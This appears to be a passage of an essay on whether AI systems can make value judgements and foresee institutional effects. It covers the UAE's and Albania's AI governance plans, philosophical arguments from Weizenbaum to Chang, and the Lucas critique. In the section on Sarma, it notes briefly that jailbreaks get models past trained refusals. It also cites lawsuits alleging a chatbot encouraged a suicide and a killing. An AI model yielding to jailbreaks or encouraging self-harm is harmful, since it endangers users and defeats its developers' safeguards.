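# Whether AI can make value judgements and foresee institutional consequences, and what follows for delegating governance decisions

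## What the claim says and what it means to delegate a governance decision

A governance decision uses public authority to set, apply or enforce rules for other people. A parliament makes one when it passes a pension law, and so does a caseworker who stops one person's pension. Officials have used software in this work for decades, mostly to calculate amounts and sort files. They now also have large language models ("models" for short), which are AI systems trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and reason. A model can read a claimant's letter, summarise the relevant law and propose an outcome with reasons.

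Many philosophers, lawyers and policy scholars think governments should leave very little decision-making to AI systems. They usually argue that these systems cannot make value judgements and lack institutional foresight, so public decisions should stay with people. Value judgements are judgements about what is good, fair or owed to someone, which facts alone do not settle. Institutional foresight means anticipating how people, agencies, courts and rules will respond to a decision over time, including effects nobody intended. Opponents reply that AI's shortcomings in these areas are small, shrinking or no worse than people's.

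### Three claims in one

The objection, as stated, combines three claims that need quite different evidence. The *ability claim* is that AI systems cannot make value judgements or foresee institutional effects at all. The *reliability claim* is that they can to some degree, but go wrong too often or too unpredictably. The *standing claim* is that they have no right to decide for others, however well they would do it. Political philosophers call that right legitimacy and distinguish it from being correct.

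People often make several of these claims at once. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) collected reactions to a system that the Albanian government had presented as a member of its cabinet. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, made the ability claim when he objected that algorithms "cannot weigh moral consequences". Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, made the standing claim when he objected that a minister is accountable to citizens and that no algorithm can be, which does not depend on Fuga being right.

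Each claim can be false while the other two are true. Suppose a wise panel rules on every type of case that an office will meet, and a simple program looks up the matching ruling. The program makes no judgements, but its answers are as good as the panel's, and a parliament could give them legal force. In the terms of this debate, the program has moral performance (it produces morally acceptable answers) without moral competence (producing them because of the considerations that make them right). A magistrate might understand fairness well and hold a valid appointment, but pass sentences that vary with her mood. Only the reliability claim is false of her. A stranger with excellent judgement who walks into a benefits office and starts signing decisions may get every one right, but those decisions aren't binding on anybody.

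A lack of ability also does not automatically remove the right to settle a matter. When two candidates tie in a British parliamentary election, the returning officer draws lots. Drawing lots involves no judgement or skill at finding the better candidate, but the loser has no ground for complaint because the method was set in law beforehand.

The claims are more closely connected in practice than in logic. Evidence about ability bears on reliability, because a system that doesn't understand what makes an answer right will probably fail on cases unlike those it has encountered. A better model could answer the reliability claim but not the standing claim, which would remain however well the model scored.

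### How a language model is trained

Arguments about ability often start from how developers make these systems. The first stage is text prediction. Developers gather trillions of words and cut them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across the whole collection. The function picks up whatever regularities help prediction, such as grammar, facts and the ways people argue about fairness. The penalty doesn't depend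 on whether a text is true or decent, so the same procedure improves the prediction of court judgments and of racist pamphlets.

After this stage, a model continues text but does not dependably answer questions. Developers therefore train it on examples of good responses and then use reward training, in which they adjust the model so that its answers score higher on a numerical measure, often one learned from human ratings. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and a separate scoring model learns to reproduce their choices. In the usual formula, a one-point lead means a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving the main model too far from its starting point. In mathematics and programming, a program can replace the raters by testing whether an answer is right. No such test exists for what a claimant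 deserves, so the measure has to come from somebody's approval, whether through ratings or through principles the developer has written down. The scoring also happens long before anyone could observe what a policy does to an institution, so this training gives little direct feedback on foresight.

### Degrees of delegation

Delegating a decision means giving a system the power to settle it in practice, whether or not an official signs it. There are degrees of delegation. At the first level, the system drafts the letter or summarises the file, and an official decides. At the second, it recommends an outcome, which an official accepts or rejects. At the third, it decides subject to human review, meaning that a person must check or approve the output before or after it takes effect. At the fourth, it decides without review, and no official looks at the case unless the citizen appeals. Manish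 Ranjan of the research firm IDC proposes a similar sorting in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*. He argues that governments should establish which decisions they can automate fully, which need human review and which people must lead.

The degree of delegation on paper can differ from the degree in practice. An official who has to approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If she approves nearly all of them, the system is deciding the cases, even though she signs every one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny, also shifts more of the decision to the system. Even a system that only drafts summaries can influence the decision, because an official who reads only the summary cannot weigh a hospital stay that it left out.

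### A value judgement inside a number

Governance decisions often contain value judgements that look like technical settings. For example, a benefits office might have 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. A system gives each claim a risk score, and the office investigates every claim above a threshold. The office can choose between two thresholds.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
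| Fraudulent claims caught, of 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 600 (60%) |
| Honest claims wrongly flagged, of 99,000 | 4,950 (5%) | 990 (1%) |
| Share of flagged claims that are honest | 85% | 62% |

Moving from setting B to setting A catches 300 more frauds and flags 3,960 more honest people, or 13.2 for each extra fraud. If *b* is the good of catching one fraud and *h* is the harm of wrongly flagging one honest claimant, setting A is better only if 300*b* is greater than 3,960*h*, that is, if catching one fraud matters more than 13.2 times as much as sparing one honest person. Anyone who chooses between the settings is judging, knowingly or not, whether catching a fraud matters that much.

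Choosing the more accurate setting is still a value judgement, because it means treating a missed fraud and a wrongly flagged claimant as equally bad. Few benefits offices would defend that judgement. Setting A classifies 94.95% of claims correctly and setting B 98.61%, but a system that flags nobody scores 99%, because only 1% of claims are fraudulent.

Data can narrow the disagreement. The office can measure how much an average fraud costs, how long flagged claimants wait for payment and how many of them fall behind on rent. It still has to decide two questions on which sensible officials with the same figures could differ: how to weigh money saved for taxpayers against hardship for people who did nothing wrong, and whether harm counts for more when the state inflicts it.

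A model can propose a threshold and give reasons for it. The ability claim is that this proposal would not be a judgement about the trade-off. The reliability claim is that the model might propose a different ratio if the office worded its question differently. The standing claim is that the 3,960 people are owed a decision by somebody who has to answer to them, even if the ratio is a good one.

The table also leaves out how people will change their behaviour once they learn the setting, because its figures describe claims from people who did not know it. Fraudulent claimants will look for what triggers a flag and avoid it. If that cuts A's catch rate from 90% to 70% while B's stays the same, A catches only 100 more frauds than B for the same 3,960 honest people, and the ratio of honest people to extra frauds caught rises from 13.2 to 39.6. Honest claimants with irregular wages, whose files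 resemble fraudulent ones, may stop claiming, and the office's accounts would record the benefits they no longer claim as a saving.

Caseworkers adapt too. Under A, roughly five of every six flagged files belong to honest people, so a caseworker may start clearing flags after a glance. If her managers count frauds found, she may instead start accepting weak evidence of fraud. Appeals may pile up until a court forbids the office to stop payments based on a flag. The right threshold depends on which of these things will happen, how fast, and how the office will respond. Predicting this requires institutional foresight.

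### Two governments that have announced delegation

The United Arab Emirates has declared the most ambitious plan. On 23 April 2026 its government announced that it would move half of federal government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. An agent is an AI system, typically a model connected to other software, that carries out a chain of steps with limited supervision, such as checking a record, completing a form and sending a reply. In the official announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, described the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". He said the government would judge ministers and directors general partly by how quickly they put the new standards in place.

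Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO and a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, called the plan reckless, citing cases such as the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme. Their objections concern AI agents' reliability and standing to decide more than their ability. They argue that a caseworker's mistake harms one person, while an agent's can reach thousands before anyone notices, and that citizens may find nobody who can tell them who decided. They also dismiss speed of adoption as "a vendor's metric". Using that metric also creates a foresight problem, because a minister whose superiors grade him on speed has a reason to declare a service ready for automation.

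The government has made real progress since April, but mostly at the lower degrees of delegation. In May the Cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, according to the state news agency WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). Two days later the government launched agents for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents* (2026) describes them as largely helping staff. The customer-service agent, for instance, finds information for the human dealing with the customer. The first phase was over by September. Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление* reports that it consisted of training, assessing services and choosing priorities, and that the government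 had yet to implement selected projects.

The most consequential step so far came in September with the UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) describes it as a set of 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and legislation, assess their impact and give ministers a final recommendation on each subject. The system is meant to help ministers decide faster. Formally it only makes recommendations, but it makes them on the matters where value judgement and foresight count most.

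On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy, with more cautious wording than April's. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) gives the target as models "supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the finance company Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that 50% is achievable if it means AI-assisted or AI-enabled services, but that problems of trust and accountability still hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. A government could reach the same 50% with agents that draft letters or with agents that refuse residence permits. The strategy also aims to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%, which no one can measure until someone decides what a good output is.

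Albania, by contrast, gave an AI a grand title but delegated very little to it. On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced Diella, an AI-generated minister, to oversee all public procurement (bne IntelliNews, *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*, 2025). Diella had begun that January as a chatbot that guided citizens through the government's online portal. Rama promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible". However, the president's decree on the new cabinet did not list Diella among the ministers. It made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", as DW noted.

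A year later the procurement role was still a plan. The head of the Public Procurement Agency said the project was in development and the people in charge had only just finished the technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026). Prosecutors had accused senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group. There is no sign that anyone used Diella to do so, but the case still counts against Rama's promise, because an agency that can configure a system can also make it favour certain bids.

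Opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that concern Diella, and on 8 October 2026 the court refused, mainly on procedural grounds. Its reasons, published on 9 November, are still the clearest official account of Diella's powers. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the court found that Diella is a platform without legal personality and is not a member of the Council of Ministers. It also found that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that responsibility stays with the official who legally holds that power. Two dissenting judges would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The majority's reasoning about public power is a version of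 the standing claim, and it does not depend on how well Diella might assess a bid.

The ruling leaves room for delegation in practice, and Rama intends to use it. *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve* describes the new procurement model he presented in November, in which AI will analyse risk and prepare documents while Diella manages a virtual file on each business. A risk score for bidders needs a threshold, just as a risk score for claimants does. Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports him as saying that losing bidders who distrust the result will be able to check every page of the process by hand.

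## Philosophical arguments that machines cannot make value judgements

The claim that machines cannot make value judgements needs an argument about what machines are. A record of bad decisions could show that today's systems are unreliable, but it could not show that machines will never be able to judge what is fair or what people owe one another. Computer scientists and philosophers have offered such arguments about the nature of machines since the 1970s. Most are based on the claim that judging requires something machines lack, such as a human upbringing or the capacity to act for moral reasons.

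### Choosing and caring

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to the question after writing ELIZA in the mid-1960s. The program imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions, and he was startled by how quickly they became emotionally involved with it. His 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, distinguishes deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's short summary of the book, deciding is computation, which someone can program, while choosing comes from judgement and involves emotions and other things that are not mathematical.

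Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and even get some of them right. His objection, in a passage that *The Limits of Computation* quotes, was that they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People learn what matters in human affairs by growing up among people.
2. A computer acquires its knowledge of the world in some other way.
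3. Its intelligence is therefore alien to some human affairs, including those that judges and psychiatrists deal with.
4. Nobody should accept decisions about those affairs that rest on an alien basis.
5. So nobody should give computers those decisions.

The argument depends on the claim that an alien basis for a decision is always unacceptable. It doesn't assume a limit on machine intelligence, since Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, wrote that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could attain. The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from elsewhere may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone who grew up there, and a computer that never has an infection may still be good at choosing antibiotics.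 Moor's example was MYCIN, a program that used more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

Moor also noticed that "bases" is ambiguous. If Weizenbaum meant the machine's inner workings, it is unclear why they should matter, since we trust competent people without knowing theirs. If he meant the reasons the machine gives, we can read them and judge whether they are good. Moor thought evaluating reasons was how to assess any decision-maker when the standards are fuzzy. For example, a colleague can check a professor's reasons for her grades even though nobody can count how many of the grades are correct.

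This works better for infections than for pensions, because whether a patient recovers doesn't depend on the doctor's values. Moor saw the difference and argued that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. He thought this would restrict them very little, because people rarely change their basic goals. But routine administration constantly involves setting priorities among goals. The benefits office does so whenever it adjusts its fraud threshold. Moor's exception would therefore leave much of ordinary government to people. He based it on the concern that a computer able to change our goals might stop working for human ends, not on a claim that computers can't make such decisions.

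Weizenbaum had a second objection, which Moor's reply doesn't address. He feared that psychotherapy by machine would lead patients to regard themselves as objects, and he thought this would make it unacceptable even if it relieved their symptoms, as lobotomy sometimes does. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) reprints his general conclusion that only humans ought to attempt some acts of thought, however intelligent machines become. This is closer to the standing claim than to the ability claim. He also thought that people, like machines, could put calculation in place of judgement. He took the contrast partly from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who had made the same complaint about policymakers.

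Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, drew a related distinction between reckoning and judgement in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Reckoning is calculation, and it is what Smith says AI does. The University of Toronto's summary of the book describes judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought with a basis in ethical commitment and responsible action. Someone who judges treats her categories as open to correction by the world. If a claimant's life doesn't fit the form, she concludes that the form is at fault, and she cares about understanding the claimant correctly. Smith concludes that computers do not judge, because they apply the categories they have and nothing is at stake for them.

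The doubtful premise is that caring is part of judging, rather than something that usually motivates people to keep judging. A tribunal member near retirement may have stopped caring about her cases and still weigh each one properly out of habit. It would be odd to say she had stopped judging. Smith might answer that she formed those habits when she did care. But then judging depends on the disposition to notice that a category has failed and to revise it, and we can ask whether a machine has that disposition without asking whether it cares.

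### Rules and reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two further arguments in 2015. Their subject was autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person directing them. As Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) explains, they started from the idea that anyone who fights should be capable of moral judgement, so a weapon that acts without a commander's direct control would need to be capable of it too. One of their arguments is that nobody can write morality down as rules:

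1. Acting well in war requires moral judgement.
2. No set of rules captures moral judgement.
3. A machine can only follow the rules that its programmers give it.
4. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

Philosophers of very different schools accept that rules are not enough. John Stuart Mill thought that no one could frame rules of conduct that needed no exceptions, and many Kantians agree that it takes judgement to apply a principle to a case. Suppose a benefits office excuses claimants who miss an appointment for "good reason", and lists illness, bereavement and cancelled trains as good reasons. Then a claimant misses her appointment to sit with a dying neighbour who brought her up. The office can add neighbours to the list, but somebody has to decide which neighbours are enough like a parent, and a rule for deciding that would also have gaps.

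The claim that machines follow written rules has become less plausible since 2015. It was a fair description of much software, but it is false of language models. Nobody gives a language model a list of good reasons for missing an appointment. The model learns from text how people write about excuses, neighbours and grief, and can then respond to a case that no one listed. Semler (2025) makes the general point in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replying to Purves and his colleagues that if the difficulty is that nobody can codify morality, then it is a difficulty with how people program machines.

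A defender could say that a trained model is still a mathematical function, so its numbers are a kind of code. But that uses "rules" in a broader sense. The case of the dying neighbour shows that no list short enough for officials to write and follow captures good judgement. The claim that no computation of any size could capture it is far stronger and needs separate evidence. Moor made this reply in 1979 to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI on whom Purves and his colleagues draw. Moor wrote that behaviour can look lawless at one level of description and be perfectly lawlike at another. A person may be unable to state the rules she follows even if someone could in principle compute what her brain does.

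Uncodifiability is therefore an argument against the ability of written programs to make value judgements, but not against that of learned ones. It still makes learned models harder to check, because if nobody can write down what counts as a good reason, nobody can write a complete automatic test of whether a model has recognised one. A person with judgement has to look at the answers.

The other argument from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would apply even to a machine that did everything right. They think it would be wrong to send a soldier to war who enlisted because he hates the enemy's race, even if he only ever killed legitimate targets. They think the same of a sociopath who is unmoved by moral reasons. They argue that acting for a reason requires attitudes that machines lack, such as taking something to count in favour of an act, so an army that deploys autonomous weapons is sending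 something like the sociopath. They consider this objection serious but not decisive, because using machines might still be justified overall if they made far fewer moral mistakes than soldiers.

Semler disputes the premise that machines must lack what is needed to act for reasons. On Semler's account, an agent responds to moral reasons if it notices the morally relevant features of a situation, counts them for or against an act, and decides differently when they are different. Suppose a man can go home by a quick route on which he would injure a bystander, or by a slower route on which he would injure no one. He has to see that the bystander would be hurt, count this against the quick route and let it affect his choice, but he doesn't have to feel anything. Semler makes a similar argument about moral concepts. Someone who has never felt pain can know that people want to avoid it, that it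 is bad to cause it, and how it changes people's behaviour. Semler takes moral understanding to consist of abilities such as explaining in one's own words why an act is wrong and drawing the right conclusion about a similar but not identical case.

Semler's reply shows only that a lack of feeling would not rule out these abilities, and Semler does not claim that existing AI systems have them. Much of the dispute can be investigated by testing for such abilities, although testing is complicated because a model may imitate reasoning it does not use.

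Even if machines cannot act for reasons, this is a weaker objection to using them in most of government than in war. Few people think it wrong for a returning officer to draw lots between tied candidates, although the officer has no reason to prefer the winner. Motives matter more when a decision expresses a view of the person, as a criminal sentence does. A government that accepted this argument would have a reason to keep machines out of sentencing, but little reason to stop them from allocating school places.

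### Experience of other people

DeVita, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, returns to Weizenbaum's point about upbringing and gives it more content. DeVita, of New York University's Center for Bioethics, divides high-stakes decisions into a factual side and a moral side, which concerns how to treat people and what one owes them. His argument is as follows:

1. Making these decisions takes relational moral knowledge, a practical grasp of how situations, conduct and other people bear on one another.
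2. One acquires this knowledge only by living among people, with a body and feelings.
3. Machines cannot live among people in that way.
4. So machines cannot make high-stakes decisions as people do.

DeVita's main example is an emergency department after a pile-up that has left more casualties than the staff can handle. Doctors have to rank the injured by urgency and revise the ranking as the situation changes, and sometimes there is no right answer. DeVita doubts that anyone could express what the doctors do in data structures and weights, and concludes that the mixture of fact and value is too complex to compute. This repeats the mistake in the uncodifiability argument, because developers of learning systems don't have to write the procedure down, even though it may well be true that no one could.

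DeVita is arguing against the philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg, who think a suitably trained system could avoid common human errors. Their example is allocating donor kidneys. Researchers would survey people about which features of a patient are morally relevant. Medical compatibility and time on the waiting list would count, race and religion would not, and some features, such as a history of alcohol abuse, would be controversial. Designers would then correct the answers for bias and combine them with ethical rules. DeVita replies that a list of features doesn't settle how much each one should count, for example whether health matters more than time spent waiting, and that the people surveyed may be wrong about what is right. He also asks whose judgements the designers should use. These are good questions, but a hospital's transplant committee has to answer them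 too. Somebody must choose the weights, and it remains open whether a machine could choose them well.

The argument about experience depends on the premise that there is only one way to acquire moral knowledge. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", attacked Weizenbaum's version of the argument in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). He pointed to people who are both deaf and blind, whose experience is very unlike other people's but who develop surprisingly similar views of the world. The example shows that different experience doesn't always prevent understanding, but it proves less than McCarthy wanted, because deaf-blind people have bodies, get hungry and depend on those who care for them, and language models don't. A better comparison might be a judge who rules on poverty, addiction or exile without having known any of them. She relies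 on other people's testimony, and an enormous amount of testimony is available as text.

DeVita could answer that testimony gives her facts, while the knowledge he means is closer to a skill. He compares it to knowing how an object's appearance will change as one moves around it. Similarly, someone can read every book on swimming and still be unable to swim. This is his best point, but it also weakens the claim that machines cannot make value judgements. We find out whether someone can swim by watching them in the water, and if moral knowledge is a skill, we should be able to tell whether a machine lacks it by how it handles unfamiliar cases.

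DeVita offers such evidence, citing a case of bromide poisoning after a patient consulted ChatGPT and lawsuits alleging that the chatbot encouraged a suicide and a killing. He acknowledges that such cases are rare. They support the reliability claim, but rare failures, even terrible ones, don't show that a system lacks moral knowledge altogether, just as they wouldn't show that doctors lack it. DeVita recommends caution and says nobody should trust these systems blindly. That advice is consistent with machines being able to make value judgements.

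### One score for everything

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, makes the more technical argument that norms cannot govern a model built by reward training. She defines a norm as a standard that applies even to situations no rule anticipated, such as not asserting what one lacks evidence for. She sets two conditions for being governed by norms.

Sarma calls one of these conditions incommensurability. The system must treat some boundaries as fixed constraints that no amount of another good can outweigh. A very large penalty for crossing a boundary would not be enough, because a large enough benefit could still exceed it. The other condition, which she calls apophatic responsiveness, is that the system must halt when a boundary is under threat, even if carrying on has the highest expected value. Her example is an aircraft whose instruments contradict each other in a storm.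 The autopilot goes on calculating from meaningless readings, while a human pilot stops relying on them because it would be impermissible to continue. Sarma thinks the alarm that triggers the halt cannot come from the system's own reasoning, because a faulty system cannot reliably work out that it is faulty, and if a second process checks the first, a third would have to check the second.

With these conditions in place, the argument is short:

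1. Norms can govern a system only if it meets both conditions.
2. Reward training combines all values into one score.
3. A system that developers trained on one score does nothing but maximise that score when it acts.
4. Such a system will trade away any boundary for enough of something else, and it never halts.
5. So norms cannot govern a reward-trained model, however large or capable it becomes.

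Sarma supports this by describing the training steps. Text prediction teaches a language model what is likely to come next, which is different from what the evidence supports. A scoring model then has to combine accuracy, politeness, brevity and safety into one number, because gradient descent, the method that adjusts the language model, needs a single quantity to improve. The last step tunes the language model to raise that number. If accuracy adds 100 points and pleasing the user adds 10, the system will stay accurate, but it will give up accuracy as soon as pleasing the user adds 101.

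This is broadly right about training. The trouble is the step from training to action. Even during training, the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model means that developers are not aiming at the highest score alone. With a penalty of strength *β*, the ideal result of training is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score/*β*)

Suppose a model starts with a 90% chance of giving an answer that respects a boundary and a 10% chance of giving one that crosses it, and the crossing answer scores one point more. A pure maximiser would always cross. With *β* = 1, the fully trained model crosses about 23% of the time. With a weaker penalty, *β* = 0.1, it crosses more than 99.9% of the time, and Sarma's worry applies again. How close training comes to maximisation therefore depends on the strength of the penalty, which the developer chooses.

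A more basic problem is that a model in use normally produces its answer without consulting the scoring model or comparing rewards. Training has left it with whatever mechanisms happened to score well, and some of these may operate the same way however much could be gained by overriding them. Suppose an engineer trains a small network to close a valve when the pressure passes a limit, using one score that combines safety and output. After training, the network receives only the pressure reading, so the prospect of extra output can't make it leave the valve open. Training on a single score can therefore produce a limit that the system doesn't trade off against other goals.

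Sarma anticipates part of this, arguing that a trained refusal is by definition a weighted component of the reward. She cites jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. In her view, a jailbreak changes the situation so that complying scores higher than refusing. But this confuses the score used to train the model with the process that now produces its answers. A jailbreak shows that the refusal covers fewer cases than the developers intended. That is a serious reliability problem in a system that handles public business, but it does not show that the system cannot make value judgements, since a persuasive caller can also talk an honest clerk into releasing a file.

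If Sarma's argument worked, it would also rule out value judgements by people, since evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success and we learn partly through reward. In an appendix on objections, Sarma answers that people are "adaptation-executors". Evolution favoured certain mechanisms because they raised fitness, but those mechanisms then run according to their own logic, and some let us override our impulses. This is a good answer, but it applies equally to models. Training favoured certain mechanisms because they raised the score, and these too may run according to their own logic. Sarma has therefore not shown that trained models are maximisers, unless whatever shaped a system must also drive it, in which case norms do not govern people either. She insists that nothing in a model lies outside the maximisation, which is the claim she needed to prove.

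A model might seem to meet the condition about halting when it declines to answer, as might an agent that stops work and passes a file to an official. Sarma would say that this is just another output, not a true suspension. She compares the alarm she has in mind to a watchdog timer, a device that resets a computer when its software hangs, but adds that a true agent's alarm must be an integral part of the agent. She therefore classes safety filters, which block certain outputs, as external management. A claimant has little reason to care whether the mechanism that stopped a wrongful decision was inside the model or next to it. Sarma's more practical point, that a filter catches only the violations on somebody's list while a norm also covers unlisted ones, is a good reason not to rely on filters alone.

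Refusing to make trade-offs is also unlikely to be the defining feature of value judgement in general. A few limits in public life, such as the ban on torture, should never be traded against other goals. But setting a fraud threshold means weighing sparing honest people against catching guilty ones, and an official who treated both goals as absolute could not set one.

### Choices with no best option

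Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, has identified a kind of choice that a system with a single score gets wrong. Her work on hard choices, including *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), describes pairs of options where neither is better and yet the two are not equal. Suppose a town council can pay for either a night bus or longer library hours, and the councillors have studied both and think that neither is better overall. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But when the bus company offers one extra stop, the councillors find the choice as hard as before, so the options were not equal. Chang says that they are "on a par".

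A single numerical scale cannot represent two options when neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose a bus service and a library are like this, and adding a stop improves the bus service without making it better than the library. If the two options had the same score, the bus service with the extra stop would have to score higher than the library. If a system instead scores the bus service at 0.71 and the library at 0.70, it will recommend the bus service as the better option, though neither is better. Reward models, which are used to train AI systems, have the same limitation. When raters split evenly between two answers, the model gives both about the same score, whether the answers are equally good or good in different ways that divide the raters.

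Chang thinks that people settle choices between options on a par by commitment. When her reasons don't decide the matter, a person can commit to one option and so give herself a new reason for it. Applied to government, the argument would be that some public choices are of this kind, that settling them well takes a commitment by the people who will live with the result, and that a system that merely ranks options settles them without anyone making that commitment. Chang herself argues that designers should build AI systems to recognise hard choices and bring people in at that point.

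Some philosophers dispute her account of these cases and think that one option is in fact better, but the councillors can't tell which. John Broome holds that it is vague which option is better. A designer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because on any of these views it is a mistake for the system to present one option as clearly better.

A system could flag such cases by using a range of weights instead of one. In the benefits office, the more aggressive threshold was better only if catching one fraud mattered more than 13.2 times as much as sparing one honest claimant. Suppose the office's governing board regards any weight between 5 and 20 as reasonable. The aggressive threshold is better at 20 and worse at 5, so the system reports that the choice depends on a value judgement and refers it to the board. If fraudsters then adapt and the break-even figure rises to 39.6, the cautious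 threshold is better at every weight in the range, and the system can recommend it without a referral. As Chang says, a small improvement does not settle the choice, since lowering the break-even figure from 13.2 to 13 still leaves it within the board's range.

The method requires someone to choose the range, which is also a value judgement. Nearly everything goes to the board if the range is wide, but narrowing it hides real disagreement. The board also can't tell from a flag whether the options are on a par or the office needs better data. Despite these problems, engineers could build the design now, using ordinary arithmetic.

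### Which arguments apply to every machine

Weizenbaum's and DeVita's arguments apply to all possible machines, because no machine will have had a human childhood. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser extend the argument about acting for the right reasons to any artificial system now in prospect, though if Semler is right, it applies only to systems that lack certain abilities. All of these arguments assume that judgement can arise in only one way. Humans are our only clear example of creatures that judge, and we can't tell from a single example which features are essential to judgement.

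The other arguments apply to particular designs. The uncodifiability argument applies to programs that people write by hand. Smith was describing the AI of 2019 and what he could foresee, and he did not rule out that a later machine might judge. Sarma says her conclusion holds at any date and any scale, but only for systems that do nothing except maximise. She calls it an open engineering question whether a different architecture could meet her conditions. Chang's point applies to any system that puts all options on one scale, including a points scheme that officials work out on paper.

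## Theoretical arguments that institutional consequences resist prediction

Even a system that weighed every value correctly could choose a bad rule if it misjudged how people would respond. Forecasting those responses differs from forecasting most events because acting on the forecast can change them. When a benefits office acts on a prediction of fraud, for example, claimants adapt, and the office's past data become a poorer guide. A weather forecaster can expect patterns from past storms to hold because a forecast doesn't change the weather.

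### Relationships that break when policy relies on them

The economist Robert Lucas gave the best-known version of this argument in 1976. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, he accepted that the large statistical models of his day forecast the economy well a few quarters ahead, but argued that this was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. The models' equations summarise decisions by people who plan ahead, such as how much to spend or when to buy machinery. Those decisions depend partly on what people expect the government to do, so a change of policy also changes the equations.

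One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. In his model, firms produce more than usual when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm mistakes part of the general rise for extra demand for its own product. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5%. Suppose also that inflation has averaged 2% for many years and everyone has expected 2%. The government then decides to hold inflation at 6%.

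| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Output compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A past year of low inflation | 1% | 2% | −0.5% |
| A past year of high inflation | 3% | 2% | +0.5% |
| First year of the new policy | 6% | 2% | +2% |
| Once people expect 6% | 6% | 6% | 0 |
| First year back at 2% | 2% | 6% | −2% |

A statistician who studied only past inflation and output would find a perfect relationship between them and predict that 6% inflation would permanently raise output by 2%. The prediction is right for a year, which may convince the government that the relationship is sound. After that the gain disappears, and returning to 2% inflation causes a slump.

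The errors can be large. Lucas re-examined an estimate of how a tax credit affects firms' investment. The estimate assumed that firms regarded every tax change as permanent, but a temporary credit gives them an extra reason to buy machines before it ends. He calculated that if firms know the credit is typically off for five years and then on for one, switching it on has about 4.5 times the estimated effect. He thought a more realistic treatment of delays would probably lower that figure.

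Charles Goodhart, a British economist, had made a similar point about monetary policy at a conference in Sydney in 1975. He said that any statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it to control something, which economists now call Goodhart's law. In a passage reprinted in *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line. He was responding to the breakdown of some monetary relationships in the 1970s, which seemed worst for the measures that the authorities had chosen as targets.

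Goodhart's Law is too broad as worded. *Two versions of Goodhart's Law* (2013) gives the counterexample of hand-washing, which is associated with lower rates of infectious disease. Requiring kitchen staff to wash their hands doesn't destroy that relationship, because the requirement doesn't change how washing affects germs. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns regularities that are real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. An official can therefore ask whether a relationship depends on people who would gain by changing what they do. For example, the link between fraud and a particular way of filling in a form depends on such people, but the link between age and the need for a hip operation doesn't.

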